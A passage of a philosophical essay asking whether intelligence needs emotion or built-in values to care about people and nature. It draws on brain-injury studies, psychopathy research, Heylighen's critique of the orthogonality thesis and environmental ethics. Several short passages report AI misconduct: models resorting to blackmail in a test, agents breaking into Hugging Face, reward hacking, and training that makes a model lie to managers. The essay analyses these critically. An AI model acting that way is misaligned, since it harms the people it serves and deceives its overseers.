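The same injuries often reduce concern for other people. Damasio calls the result "acquired" sociopathy, although he adds that his patients are rarely violent and differ in several ways from people who grow up as sociopaths. He retells the case of a New York stockbroker, a polite and considerate man of thirty-nine who lost much of both frontal lobes to a tumour in the early 1930s. Afterwards the stockbroker boasted constantly and made cruel remarks about his wife. He showed no sign of feeling for anyone else, and no embarrassment or sadness about what had happened to him.

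Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), including Damasio, provide more systematic evidence in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*. They recruited six patients with ventromedial damage on both sides of the brain. A neuropsychologist who did not know the hypotheses used interviews and family reports to rate each patient's capacity for empathy, embarrassment and guilt. Five of the six had severe impairments in all three. Their general intelligence was largely intact, and earlier research had found that people with this kind of damage still know their society's moral rules.

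However, they had learned those rules before their injuries. People who suffer the damage as children seem to fare worse. Damasio describes a patient injured around birth whose behaviour was never normal, although he was not stupid. Two other people, who suffered frontal damage before they were sixteen months old, grew up to lie and steal without remorse, and one of them dangerously neglected her baby. Unlike Elliot, both reasoned about moral problems like much younger people. Two cases cannot prove much, but they suggest that children need emotion to learn morality, and that adults can keep that knowledge after losing much of the emotion.

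### Moral dilemmas after ventromedial damage

Koenigs and colleagues asked three groups to judge 50 short scenarios: their six patients, twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain, and twelve healthy people. Eighteen scenarios had nothing to do with morality. Eleven were "impersonal" moral dilemmas, such as diverting the runaway trolley in Railton's polls towards one person. The other 21 were "personal" moral dilemmas and described actions most people find much more upsetting, such as pushing the man off the footbridge.

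The three groups gave similar answers to the first two kinds of scenario but differed on some of the personal dilemmas. In eight of the personal dilemmas, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of looking after it, every patient rejected the proposed action, as did everyone or all but one person in the healthy group. The other 13, such as smothering a baby to save a group of people, divided healthy people. In all 13, a larger share of the patients than of either other group approved of the action. The patients' odds of approving were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the other brain-damaged group. If a healthy person were equally likely to approve or disapprove of smothering the baby, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that a patient approved about 82 per cent of the time.

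Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on rules they still knew, one against harming people and another in favour of saving as many as possible. Both rules lead to the same answer about the abandoned baby. They conflict in the hard cases, where horror at killing someone with one's own hands usually helps people decide. The patients seem to have felt less of that horror.

Their answers don't by themselves show a loss of concern. Someone who approves of smothering one person to save several may care too little about the victim, or may care about all of them equally. A utilitarian philosopher with healthy emotions might give the same answer. *The role of social cognition in decision making* also points out that the scenarios are hypothetical, and compares the result with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to share some money and the other either accepts or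 leaves both with nothing. When real money was at stake, patients with ventromedial damage rejected unfair offers more often than other people did, apparently out of anger. The damage therefore seems to weaken compassion and guilt while leaving some other emotions poorly controlled.

Later findings are mostly consistent with those of Koenigs and colleagues about the dilemmas. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* reports that people with frontotemporal dementia, a disease that often blunts social emotion, also approve more often of harming one person to save several. According to its title, the paper found a similar pattern in alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own feelings. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with damage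 to the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, approved of such sacrifices less often than healthy people, and their skin responses showed more emotional arousal.

Emotion may not be the whole explanation. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (2018), a review, reports that patients with ventromedial damage tend to judge an act by its result and overlook the intention behind it. For example, they might be lenient towards someone who tried to poison a friend and failed. The review suggests they have trouble thinking about anything beyond what is in front of them, including other people's intentions and the future effects of an action. If that is right, they may feel less for the victim partly because they do not picture the death vividly.

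### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a different test case because it usually begins early in life and involves no obvious injury. Sinnott-Armstrong's *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* describes it as a continuum of traits that includes superficial charm, lying, impulsiveness and, most importantly, a profound lack of empathy, remorse or guilt. Psychologists distinguish *cognitive empathy*, which is knowing what another being feels, from *affective empathy*, which is being moved by it. A swindler who senses that a widow is lonely and uses this to get at her savings has cognitive empathy but lacks affective empathy.

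The common picture of psychopaths as swindlers of this kind is partly right, but some psychopaths also have trouble knowing what others feel, especially fear. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, asked people about harming others and about frightening them. Those with high and low psychopathy scores were equally likely to condemn physical harm. But those with high scores saw less wrong with threatening to injure someone, and judged it no different from acts that neither frightened nor hurt anyone. They seem not to have understood that fear is bad in itself.

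Much of the early evidence on whether psychopaths know right from wrong came from a test first designed for children. As *Psychopaths and blame* explains, children as young as three think it would be fine to talk in class if the teacher allowed it, but they say that hitting someone would be wrong whatever the teacher said. Rules like the one against talking are called *conventional*, and rules like the one against hitting are called *moral*. In the 1990s, the psychologist James Blair gave a version of the test to a small group of psychopaths, who failed to distinguish the two kinds. Blair proposed that they could not see why hitting was different from talking because they did not empathise with victims.

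But the psychopaths, surprisingly, tended to treat *every* rule as moral, as if talking in class would be wrong even with permission. Offenders might well answer this way to impress the authorities, whatever they really thought. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, therefore gave 109 prisoners a version of the test that forced them to sort the acts into two kinds, which made it harder to look good by condemning everything. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did, but some particular psychopathic traits did, and so did IQ. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

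Other tests have found differences, mostly modest. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopathic offenders were more willing than other offenders to excuse someone who had harmed another person by accident, perhaps because the victim's suffering affected them less. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with a total of 4,376 people and found only a small link between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement. Some studies may also have missed differences because the effects of different traits cancelled out. In *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of 60 offenders, different psychopathic traits were associated with opposite answers to moral dilemmas.

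People's moral judgments often differ from what they would do. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked 102 students whether sacrificing one person to save several was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with stronger psychopathic traits were more willing to do it but no more likely to call it acceptable. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review, describes a study that asked some participants for their own view of various acts and others for society's view. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ from others partly in what they think society condemns and partly in how far they share its standards.

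Psychopaths come fairly close to being real amoralists. They usually know the rules nearly as well as other people but care much less about those the rules protect. This is probably the best evidence that human concern depends on affective empathy, guilt or something similar, since psychopaths' moral knowledge does not make up for lacking these. The evidence is correlational, though, and psychopaths are often impulsive as well as unfeeling. An impulsive person may hurt even people he cares about.

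Psychopathy also poses a problem for version A. Psychopaths may feel little guilt or pity, but despite their lack of concern for others, they still energetically pursue goals such as money, sex and status.

### Doing good without sympathy

Kant thought that people who feel little sympathy can still treat others well for reasons other than self-interest. If he was right, concern for others does not depend entirely on sympathy. He imagined a man, cold by temperament and indifferent to other people's suffering, who helps them anyway because he sees that he ought to. Kant thought this man's help had more moral worth than the help of someone who simply enjoyed being kind.

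Real examples are harder to find. James Fallon, a neuroscientist in California, discovered by chance that his own brain scan resembled those of the psychopathic killers he was studying. He had never been violent, but his family agreed that he was cold. By his own account, he then tried to treat his wife and others better by asking himself what a good person would do. He said he did this out of pride, to prove that he could, so emotion still motivated him even though he felt little sympathy.

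The philosopher Jeanette Kennett argues that autistic people offer a better case. Many of them have difficulty with cognitive empathy, or working out what others feel, yet they are often unusually conscientious and insist on treating people fairly. Kennett thinks this shows a moral motive that comes from reason rather than empathy. But autistic people are often upset by another person's distress once they know about it, so they are nearly the reverse of the swindler and a poor example of people without emotion.

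Damasio would probably doubt that anyone acts purely on principle. He suggests that even a parent who risks death to save a child is influenced by markers that make losing the child seem worse than the danger. Similarly, a person who returns a lost wallet out of duty may be avoiding the shame of keeping it. Damasio says this does not make the person selfish. But it does mean that good conduct without sympathy is weak evidence that humans can behave well without any emotion, and no one has clearly shown that they can.

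In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom criticises empathy, by which he means feeling what you think others feel. He compares it to a spotlight because it focuses on one person and leaves out everyone else. We empathise more easily with people who are attractive, nearby or like us, and a single trapped child can move us more than a famine. Bloom describes an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues in which people could move a ten-year-old girl with a fatal illness up a waiting list for treatment, ahead of children with a stronger claim. Those who had tried to imagine her feelings were more likely to move her up.

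Bloom also argues that empathy can lead to cruelty, because feeling a victim's pain can make us want to hurt whoever we blame for it. Politicians who want a war tell stories about the enemy's atrocities, and lynch mobs in the American South often acted in the name of white women whom they believed Black men had assaulted. In another experiment he cites, people read about a student who badly needed money and was competing with a stranger for a prize. Those who felt for her gave the stranger, who had done nothing wrong, a larger dose of painfully hot sauce.

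Bloom's examples show that empathy is a bad guide to whom we should help and how much. They do not show that we could do without emotion, and Bloom does not claim this. He recommends what he calls rational compassion, in which a person cares about others without sharing their pain and uses reason to decide how to help. This compassion is still a feeling of warmth towards people. Reason can help a person direct it more fairly, but Bloom leaves open whether reason could produce it in a mind that lacked it.

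### What carries over to machines

*Caring Machines*, an essay published by Edge, uses the case of Elliot to argue that we have nothing to fear from thinking machines unless they can also feel. According to the essay, making a decision requires wanting one outcome more than another, and wanting is fundamentally emotional. No formula can tell you, for example, whether to choose an apple or an orange. A machine that could not want anything would be like a person too depressed to get up, "forever bedbound".

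But Elliot had a human brain, which evolved to use emotion in making decisions. When an injury damages one part of such a brain, the rest may cope badly, but this doesn't show that an intelligence built differently would need emotion to decide. A chess program stops searching when its time runs out, and if two moves have the same score, it can take the first on the list. A program that chose between two appointment dates this way would spend half an hour on them only if its time limit were that long.

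Elliot's case suggests that besides ranking its options, a mind needs something to make it stop comparing them and act on the result. In people, emotion seems to play a large part in both. An engineer could instead give an optimiser a time limit and a rule that it must carry out the winning option. Whether these count as functional emotions depends partly on how the term is defined. They do not obviously require feeling, and if Damasio is right about unconscious markers, much of what emotion contributes here does not require feeling in humans either.

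The evidence from the patients and the psychopaths makes it likely that people come to care about one another largely through emotion, and children may also need emotion to learn what morality is about. This supports version B's premise about humans. It gives little support to the premise that a machine without emotion could have concern only if someone put it there, because all of the evidence comes from humans.

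Psychopaths show the same gap between moral knowledge and moral concern that Dung imagines in a superintelligence. This finding does apply more widely, because one example is enough to show that such a gap is possible. We could not conclude that a machine cared just because it gave excellent answers to moral questions.

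## Whether intelligence can work without built-in values

Under the orthogonality thesis, skill at planning is separate from goals. Some critics object that no mind could have the skill without already having values. The world contains far more facts and possible actions than any mind could examine, so a mind has to ignore nearly all of them, and its values determine which ones. Someone crossing a busy road notices the lorry and not the colour of the driver's hat, because she wants to stay alive. Damasio's somatic markers, which lead a person to reject bad options before reasoning about them, would be one way for values to narrow the choices.

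If these critics are right, nobody could build a brilliant planner and then choose its goal. Concern for people might even come with intelligence, which would undermine version B.

### Emotion as part of thinking

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Ulric Neisser complained that computer programs did not think as people do. He said that human thinking is bound up with emotion and nearly always serves several motives at once. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, replied in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) that a program could have both features.

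Simon thinks a system can serve several motives without emotion. A program can put its goals in a queue, or judge a single choice by several criteria. His example of the second is a gentleman whose dinner has to meet other standards besides satisfying his hunger, so he puts on a dinner jacket and eats cooked, legally obtained roast beef with a knife and fork.

But some events cannot wait in a queue, so a mind also needs a process that watches for them and can interrupt whatever else it is doing. Simon thought that much of what we call emotional behaviour comes from such interruptions. For example, a trained soldier who hears aircraft approaching drops what he is doing and starts a practised routine. Simon assumed that the feeling of fear comes afterwards, from the body's arousal, and he largely left it aside. He was describing a functional emotion, which a machine could have.

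The philosopher Aaron Sloman and his colleague Monica Croucher took up the idea in *Why robots will have emotions* (1981), which describes how one motive can disturb the processes that another has started. In *What Are Emotion Theories About?* (2004), Sloman says they had argued only that a robot with limited resources in a fast-changing world would need mechanisms that made emotional states *possible*, not that intelligence requires emotion, as many readers thought. Similarly, a building needs a sensitive fire alarm, which burnt toast will sometimes set off, but the building does not need those false alarms.

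Sloman thinks the claim that intelligence requires emotion is trivial if "emotion" covers every goal and preference, since a mind must prefer something in order to choose. He thinks the claim is false if "emotion" refers to states in which one part of the mind disrupts another, since such states often get in the way of sensible decisions. He also argues that Damasio's patients, who lost both emotion and good judgement, don't show that intelligence requires emotion, because both abilities might use the same machinery without either depending on the other.

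Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, thought it was a mistake to contrast emotion with thinking. He described each emotion as a way of thinking in which some goals gain priority and some mental resources switch off. Fear, for example, gives priority to avoiding certain things. In *Thinking* (2005), a draft chapter of his book *The Emotion Machine*, he proposes that the mind contains "Critics" that detect when it is stuck and switch it to another approach. Anger might help solve a problem that patient analysis had only made harder. Minsky suggests that Elliot's injury damaged some of his Critics, so that he could no longer make decisions and lost his emotions because nothing was left to trigger them.

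Minsky argued that new high-level goals need an outside source, so values do not arise from intelligence alone. An animal can discover by trial and error that pressing a lever brings food, but this teaches it only a new way to reach a goal it already had. Children get new high-level goals from people they are attached to, whose praise makes them proud and whose scolding makes them ashamed. Minsky's view is closer to version B than to the objection, since someone else has to supply the values.

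### The frame problem

A puzzle called the *frame problem* gives the objection a more technical basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains that it began as a difficulty in programming robots with formal logic. Suppose a robot has two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its position. If it paints a box blue and then moves it to the garden, it cannot conclude that the box is still blue, because it has no rule that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged. A programmer could add a rule for everything each action leaves unchanged, but 100 actions and 1,000 properties would require nearly 100,000 rules. Researchers have more or less solved this version of the problem by having programs assume that things stay the same unless there is evidence of change.

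Philosophers are more interested in a wider problem about relevance. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, the teapot stays where it was, but a spoon resting in the cup moves too. A robot that knew as much as a person could not recheck every fact each time it moved an arm. It should check only the relevant facts, but which facts are relevant depends on its task. It matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot if the robot is making tea, and that the shelf where the cup stood is now exposed if it is cleaning the cupboard. The philosopher Jerry Fodor compared this to Hamlet's problem of knowing when to stop thinking.

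Planning is also difficult because the number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of steps. A machine that has 10 options at each of 20 steps has 10<sup>20</sup> possible plans. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need more than 3,000 years, and one more step would multiply that time by ten. If a filter ruled out all but two options at each step, only 2<sup>20</sup> plans (about a million) would remain, and the same computer could check them in a thousandth of a second. But it would find a good plan only if the filter had kept the right options.

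Planning can be easier than these numbers make it look. In a town with 1,000 junctions and ten roads leading from each, a delivery van has 10<sup>20</sup> possible routes of twenty roads, but a program does not have to compare them all. It can work out the quickest way to reach each junction by one road, then by two, and so on, which takes about 20 × 1,000 × 10 = 200,000 small calculations. This works because the rest of the journey depends only on where the van is, not on how it got there. Few real situations are this simple, so a planner in the wider world probably does need some kind of filter.

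### Heylighen's argument

Francis Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, uses this need for a filter to argue against the standard warning about AI. His August 2026 paper, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, begins with living things, which have to keep rebuilding themselves to stay alive. Natural selection removes those that do it badly. But an animal that learned only from fatal mistakes would soon die, so organisms evolved internal checks that reject a bad action before it can kill them. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. The psychologist Donald Campbell called these checks *vicarious selectors*, because they stand in for natural selection.

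More recently evolved selectors work further in advance. Pain makes you pull back from a thorn, while imagining the pain keeps you out of the bush. According to Heylighen, people have a huge number of these selectors and no single score that combines them. They often conflict, which he considers an advantage because each can limit the others. He concludes that knowledge and values evolved together. Our eyes, for instance, pick out dangers and opportunities and mostly ignore the background.

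Language models acquired their filters differently. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>2000</sup> possible 500-word answers. A model builds its answer a little at a time rather than surveying them all, choosing words that plausibly follow the text so far. It has learned what is plausible from billions of human documents. Their writers mostly wanted readers to find their arguments acceptable, so Heylighen expects a plausible continuation to be decent as well as sensible. Asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is", a model will almost certainly say that it is wrong. He argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models because they learn facts and values together.

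Heylighen then imagines asking a language model to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible. Its answer would cover machinery and materials, perhaps even new molecular techniques. He puts the probability that it would propose using human bodies at zero, even if the technology allowed it, because hardly anything in the text it was trained on would make that a plausible next step.

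A company could instead try to force a model to care only about paperclips. Heylighen thinks this would remove the filters that made it intelligent, because it would have to judge every option by its effect on the number of paperclips. To remove every obstacle to production, for example, it would have to consider hurricanes, termites, software bugs and nesting birds. Replacing wood with metal would stop the termites but introduce rust. Even a computer made from every particle in the universe could not check all the combinations, so he considers the catastrophe astronomically implausible.

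Heylighen does not think all AI would be safe. He warns that if AI agents could copy themselves with variations, selection might favour those that spread best, and the agents could evolve values that conflict with ours.

### Whether the filter has to be humane

Heylighen is probably right that no real mind could consider everything. In a complicated world, an optimiser would have to guess which actions were worth considering before scoring them.

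But the filter need not favour people. Heylighen himself says that natural selection promotes selfishness, and that an evolved drive for dominance helps explain why history is full of wars, coups and poisonings. A Roman who plotted to poison the emperor had a full set of vicarious selectors, which would have helped him notice who tasted the food and which guard might take a bribe.

The robot with the cup shows how a filter can depend on the task. A robot clearing a forest would need to consider the slope of the ground and the thickness of the trunks, but not a nest in the branches. A better filter would help it fell the trees faster. A robot protecting the same forest would need to notice the nest, but only because it already had a reason to protect it.

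### Filters in games and proofs

Heylighen gives chess as one example of an impossible search. With about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, there are roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Yet a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and today's programs are far stronger. They play extremely well without examining every sequence.

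Early chess programs relied on rules that people had written. Simon describes some that chose moves by considering the safety of their pieces and control of the centre. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned its own filter by starting with only the rules of chess and playing millions of games against itself. Its neural network learned which moves were worth considering and how promising each position was, but nothing about anyone's welfare. AlphaZero then beat the chess program Stockfish while examining only about a thousandth as many positions per second.

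AlphaZero also had only one goal, to win. Heylighen argues that a machine with a single goal would be overwhelmed because it would ignore every selector independent of that goal. But AlphaZero learned to pay attention to the moves that tended to lead to wins, so its goal produced its filter. Similarly, in Heylighen's account of evolution, a huge variety of selectors all arise because they promote fitness. A machine could perhaps develop many useful filters by learning to make paperclips.

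Theorem-proving systems work in a similar way. In Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, for example, a neural network suggests promising steps in a proof, and a separate program checks that they are valid. These systems often learn from human mathematics or computer code first, so they are a less pure example than AlphaZero. But what they learn about promising steps still concerns mathematics, not how to treat people.

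Heylighen accepts that more computing power greatly helps with chess, coding and proofs, but replies that these problems are well structured, whereas societies and ecosystems are so uncertain that extra reasoning soon stops helping. His reply is reasonable, since AlphaZero's success does not establish that a machine could manage in the wider world with a filter learned entirely without people. Such a machine might well have to learn a great deal about what people value, but it would not have to share those values.

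The machine could still do harm under uncertainty, because it would need only a plan good enough to succeed, not the best possible one. People have cleared whole forests without first listing everything that might go wrong. Rangers likewise protect forests by dealing with the most likely threats, though no one could list them all. If an incomplete search were enough to stop a machine from destroying a forest, it would also stop a machine from protecting one.

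### Whether inherited values would last

Heylighen's argument is more persuasive when applied to language models. The leading AI systems learn from human writing, and if asked to design a paperclip factory, they would probably design a fairly ordinary one. The original paperclip maximiser is therefore a poor description of them.

But putting the probability at zero is overconfident. People also write thrillers, war plans and accounts of successful frauds, and a model that predicts human text has to learn from these. The most plausible continuation depends on the context, so in a story about a ruthless person it may be a ruthless act. Heylighen worries that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the boss, and models have resorted to blackmail in a test scenario. He thinks developers can prevent such obvious wrongdoing by training models to refuse it. That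 may be so, but the protection would then come from deliberate training, not just from the values in human text. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so even though they had presumably learned from plenty of human writing.

A further difficulty is that developers keep training models after the models have learned from human text. Heylighen assumes that training a model to maximise one thing would remove the filters it had inherited. Such training seems more likely to keep the useful filters and weaken those that got in the way. Suppose a company rewarded a model only for increasing paperclip production. The training would tend to preserve what the model knew about steel, factories and persuading managers, because that knowledge would help increase production. If lying to the managers also increased production, the training would tend to make the model less honest.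 A value that didn't affect production might survive, but not reliably, because researchers have found that training on a narrow task can change a model's values well outside that task.

Heylighen gives good reasons not to train a model this way. It would probably become less creative and less useful. It might also learn *reward hacking*, or exploiting loopholes, like the video-game systems that circled endlessly to collect points. A sensible company would therefore avoid such training, but these reasons do not show that the resulting machine would be harmless, and one that exploited loopholes could be quite dangerous.

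He also accepts that a language model's values, which he calls "acquired preferences", are less persistent than biological ones. This weakens his argument against orthogonality, because even if a model learns its knowledge and values together, later training might change the values and leave most of the knowledge intact.

### Needing some values and needing humane ones

Heylighen defines values very broadly, as "systematic preferences". By this definition, a chess program that consistently favours moves towards the centre of the board has a value. Intelligence then quite plausibly requires values, since any mind that acts must prefer some outcomes, and one in a complicated world must ignore most of what it could think about. But Sloman's criticism of claims about emotion also applies here. If "values" includes any systematic preference, we can infer little from the conclusion about how a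 machine would treat people. If it means moral values, the chess programs and the poisoner are counterexamples to the claim that intelligence requires them.

The broad conclusion still somewhat weakens the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which is that a pointless goal is no handicap. If a planner has to learn what is relevant to its goal, replacing that goal may make it less skilful, at least for a while. A machine trained to fell trees might at first be bad at conserving them. But this does not show that a highly intelligent machine must care about forests or people, and it does not refute Bostrom's weaker claim about what is possible in principle.

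Heylighen's claims about language models are a greater threat to version B. A model that came to care about people just by learning from human writing would refute the deliberate reading of version B. But Heylighen does not think language models have goals of their own. He thinks they pursue goals that users give them, guided by preferences they have picked up from us. Such a model might refuse to harm people without having any intrinsic concern for them.

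## Where concern for nature comes from

Arguments for concern about people do not carry over easily to nature. Kant's argument covers only beings that can choose their own goals, which a peat bog cannot do. The children Railton describes learned to help people by working out what those people wanted, but a bog wants nothing. Many people still care about bogs, whales and obscure beetles for their own sake. Philosophers disagree about whether this concern comes from human feeling, from reasoning, or from a value that nature would have even if nobody noticed it. A mind without feeling could share the concern on some of these accounts but not on others.

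### Sympathy and the land ethic

Hume thought that morality begins in feeling, and that people come to share each other's feelings through sympathy, which is naturally strongest towards family and neighbours. He thought that humaneness requires us to treat animals gently, but that we don't owe them justice.

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin tried to explain how sympathy could spread beyond the tribe. Our ancestors lived in small tribes, which did better when their members helped one another. As tribes joined to form nations, people could reason that they ought to extend their sympathy to countrymen they would never meet, and eventually to all of humanity. Darwin thought kindness to animals was among the last to develop.

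Reason contributes to concern for nature, but only by widening a sympathy that people already have. Darwin thought that any animal with strong social instincts would develop a conscience if it became intelligent enough, though perhaps one very unlike ours. If people grew up as hive bees do, he suggested, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. A machine with no social instincts would have no sympathy for its intelligence to widen, and one with strange instincts might develop a conscience that led it to act in ways we would hate.

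The American forester Aldo Leopold proposed a further extension in *A Sand County Almanac* (1949). His *land ethic* treats soil, water, plants and animals as members of a community that includes us. Leopold wrote that an act is right when it tends to preserve "the integrity, stability, and beauty of the ...". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* (2002), he left no systematic theory to support this. The philosopher J. Baird Callicott tried to build one from the ideas of Hume and Darwin. He argued that humans evolved to feel loyal to their communities, and that people who learn from ecology that they also belong to a community of living things should come to feel loyal to it too.

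Leopold, quoted in *The Last Man* (Lamb 2018), could not conceive of an ethical relation to land "without love, respect, and admiration". An unfeeling machine could learn every food web in a marsh, but this would change its priorities only if it already gave weight to the communities it belonged to. An engineer might build in that loyalty without feeling, since Callicott's reasoning requires only a disposition that changes with beliefs about membership. But the machine would share no ancestors with the marsh's living things and might not depend on them, so it could reasonably deny that it was a member of their community.

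### Kant and Korsgaard on animals

Kant held that we have no duties *to* animals, only duties to people that concern animals. He thought that someone who is cruel to a dog becomes hardened and more likely to be cruel to people. He objected to the wanton destruction of beautiful crystals and plants for a similar reason. He thought it weakened our disposition to love things without wanting to use them, and that this disposition helps prepare us for morality.

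Kant's argument for respecting people does not start from sympathy, but his case for protecting animals and nature relies heavily on human feeling. That case gives an unfeeling machine no reason to spare a dog or a plant. The machine has no sympathy that cruelty could dull, so it could torment dogs and still treat people exactly as before.

Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher who largely follows Kant, argues in *Fellow Creatures* (2018) that Kant was wrong to think we owe animals nothing. Suppose I am hungry and think others ought to respect my interest in eating. I cannot be valuing only my ability to reason, because a purely rational being would never be hungry. I am treating the good of a creature that can be hungry as something that matters, and a fox is such a creature too. Foxes cannot reason about duties, so they owe us nothing, but we can still owe them something.

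Korsgaard's argument starts from needs the reasoner experiences. A machine that had never been hungry or in pain could follow every step as an account of how humans ought to think without concluding that it applied to itself. The argument also supports direct protection only for creatures that can experience their lives as going well or badly. It would support protecting a forest as their habitat, but not protecting a rare moss for its own sake.

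Paul Taylor argued that every living thing, down to the microbes, has a good of its own that others can help or harm, whether or not it has experiences, and that all living things have equal worth. A machine could recognise this kind of good without feeling anything, because whether drought harms a moss is a matter of biology. But HIV also has a good of its own in this sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, and that gives us no reason to promote that good. So a machine could know what would benefit a living thing without having a reason to benefit it.

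### Value with nobody there to see it

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that no one would think it rational to produce beauty in nature if no human could ever contemplate it. G. E. Moore disagreed in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He asked his readers to imagine a world of mountains, rivers and sunsets in perfect proportion, and another that was a heap of filth. Moore thought it would be better for the beautiful world to exist, even if no human ever saw either.

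He called this way of testing for intrinsic value the *method of isolation*. We imagine that a thing exists alone and ask whether its existence would be good. This excludes any value it has through its effects on something else, such as the pleasure it gives a visitor.

In 1903, Moore thought unseen beauty had some value, though very little compared with the enjoyment of it. Lamb reports that by 1912 it seemed to Moore that nothing could be intrinsically good unless it contained some feeling. In 1942 he wrote that no state of affairs could be good unless somebody was having an experience. On this later view, an Earth populated only by plants and unfeeling machines would have no intrinsic value, while one with otters might have some. But a mind would not need feelings of its own to judge that the otters' lives are good.

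The philosopher and theologian Holmes Rolston found value in species and in the natural processes that produce them. He thought it would be wrong to wipe out a rare butterfly just to raise the price of specimens collectors already owned. He argued that a species is usually worth more than any one of its members, because its loss is a loss of genetic possibilities, and deliberately destroying it shows disrespect for the processes that produce individual creatures.

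If Rolston or the younger Moore was right, nature would be valuable whatever anyone felt, and an unfeeling machine could in principle discover this. But it would still need a motive to protect nature, which is the problem of moral internalism again. It is also unclear how the machine would discover nature's value. Moore's method is to ask ourselves what we would judge to be good, and we have no instrument for checking the answer. A machine that used this method might have only human judgements to rely on.

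### The last man

The philosopher Richard Routley (later Richard Sylvan) devised the best-known test of these judgements in a 1973 paper. In it, one man has survived the collapse of the world system. He sets about eliminating, "as far as he can, every living thing, animal or plant". We can suppose he kills the animals painlessly. He then dies, so no human is left to miss what he destroyed.

Routley argued against a principle he thought central to Western ethics, that people may do what they like as long as they neither harm others nor risk harming themselves irreparably.

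1. If this principle is correct, the last man does nothing wrong.
2. The last man does do something wrong.
3. Therefore the principle is not correct.

Routley added a case about the *last people* to address the possible objection that the man acts wrongly only because he destroys things for fun. Radiation has made everyone sterile, so the members of a large final generation know that no one will come after them. They humanely kill every wild animal, empty the seas of fish and replace the remaining forests with quarries and plantations. They do this for familiar reasons, such as meeting their reasonable needs or keeping everyone in work. Routley thought they behaved badly too.

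Philosophers often take these cases to show that nature has intrinsic value, since nobody will be left to find it useful. Lamb points out that Routley's 1973 paper does not mention intrinsic value, and that the last man case counts only against the principle about freedom. Intrinsic value would explain why the man acts wrongly, but so might something else, such as the contempt his act expresses. Stanley Benn, a colleague of Routley's, extended the case to art. He suggested that if everyone were certain to die next Christmas Day, anyone who cared about art would feel additional regret if some great works perished too.

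Don Mannison, another Australian philosopher, replied that the argument depends on the "feel" of an imaginary situation. He asked what anyone could say to people who did not share the feeling, apart from calling them morally immature. Even a survey in which most people condemned the last man would show only how people respond, not that they are right. Altshuler, in *The Value of Nonhuman Nature*, likewise separates explaining our experience of value in nature from justifying it.

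Mannison's reply proves less about nature than it seems to, because our moral judgments about people rest on intuitions too. If two people were left on Earth and one painlessly killed the other in her sleep, almost everyone would condemn it, and it would be just as hard to persuade someone who disagreed. A feeling may also alert us to something real, as a headache can be the first sign of a gas leak.

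The reply is a stronger objection to the hope that a machine would condemn the last man on its own. The machine could check that the argument was valid and predict that most people would accept the second premise. But it would have no reason to accept that premise itself unless it trusted our intuitions or had learned similar ones. A machine that outlived humanity and covered the planet with factories would be in much the same position as the last people, and its reasons would seem good enough to it.

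### What studies of people have found

If people care about nature largely through feeling, those who feel more should generally do more to protect it. Psychologists usually report the strength of such a link as a correlation, r, which is 0 when there is no straight-line relationship and 1 when there is a perfect one. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other, so with a correlation of 0.37 that share is about 14 per cent.

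Mackay and Schmitt (2019) combined many studies of whether people who feel connected to nature behave in more environmentally friendly ways. Shipley and van Riper (2022), in *Pride and guilt predict pro-environmental behavior*, did the same for pride and guilt. Both teams analysed correlational studies, which measure existing feelings and behaviour, separately from experiments, most of which try to change what people feel.

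| Feeling | r in correlational studies | r in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to nature | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Pride | 0.47 (anticipated pride) | 0.17 |
| Guilt | 0.39 (anticipated guilt) | 0.26 |

The correlational figures cannot show that feeling causes the behaviour. Someone who cycles to work for the exercise may later become proud of helping the environment. The experiments are better evidence of cause, but their effects are much smaller. Mackay and Schmitt also found that studies with positive results were more likely to be published, so they added unpublished ones to correct for this. However, the experiments may underestimate the effect of a deep attachment to nature. According to NAAEE's *Do people who feel connected to nature do more to protect it?*, most of them used brief exposure to images or videos, which may not be enough to make anyone feel at one with nature.

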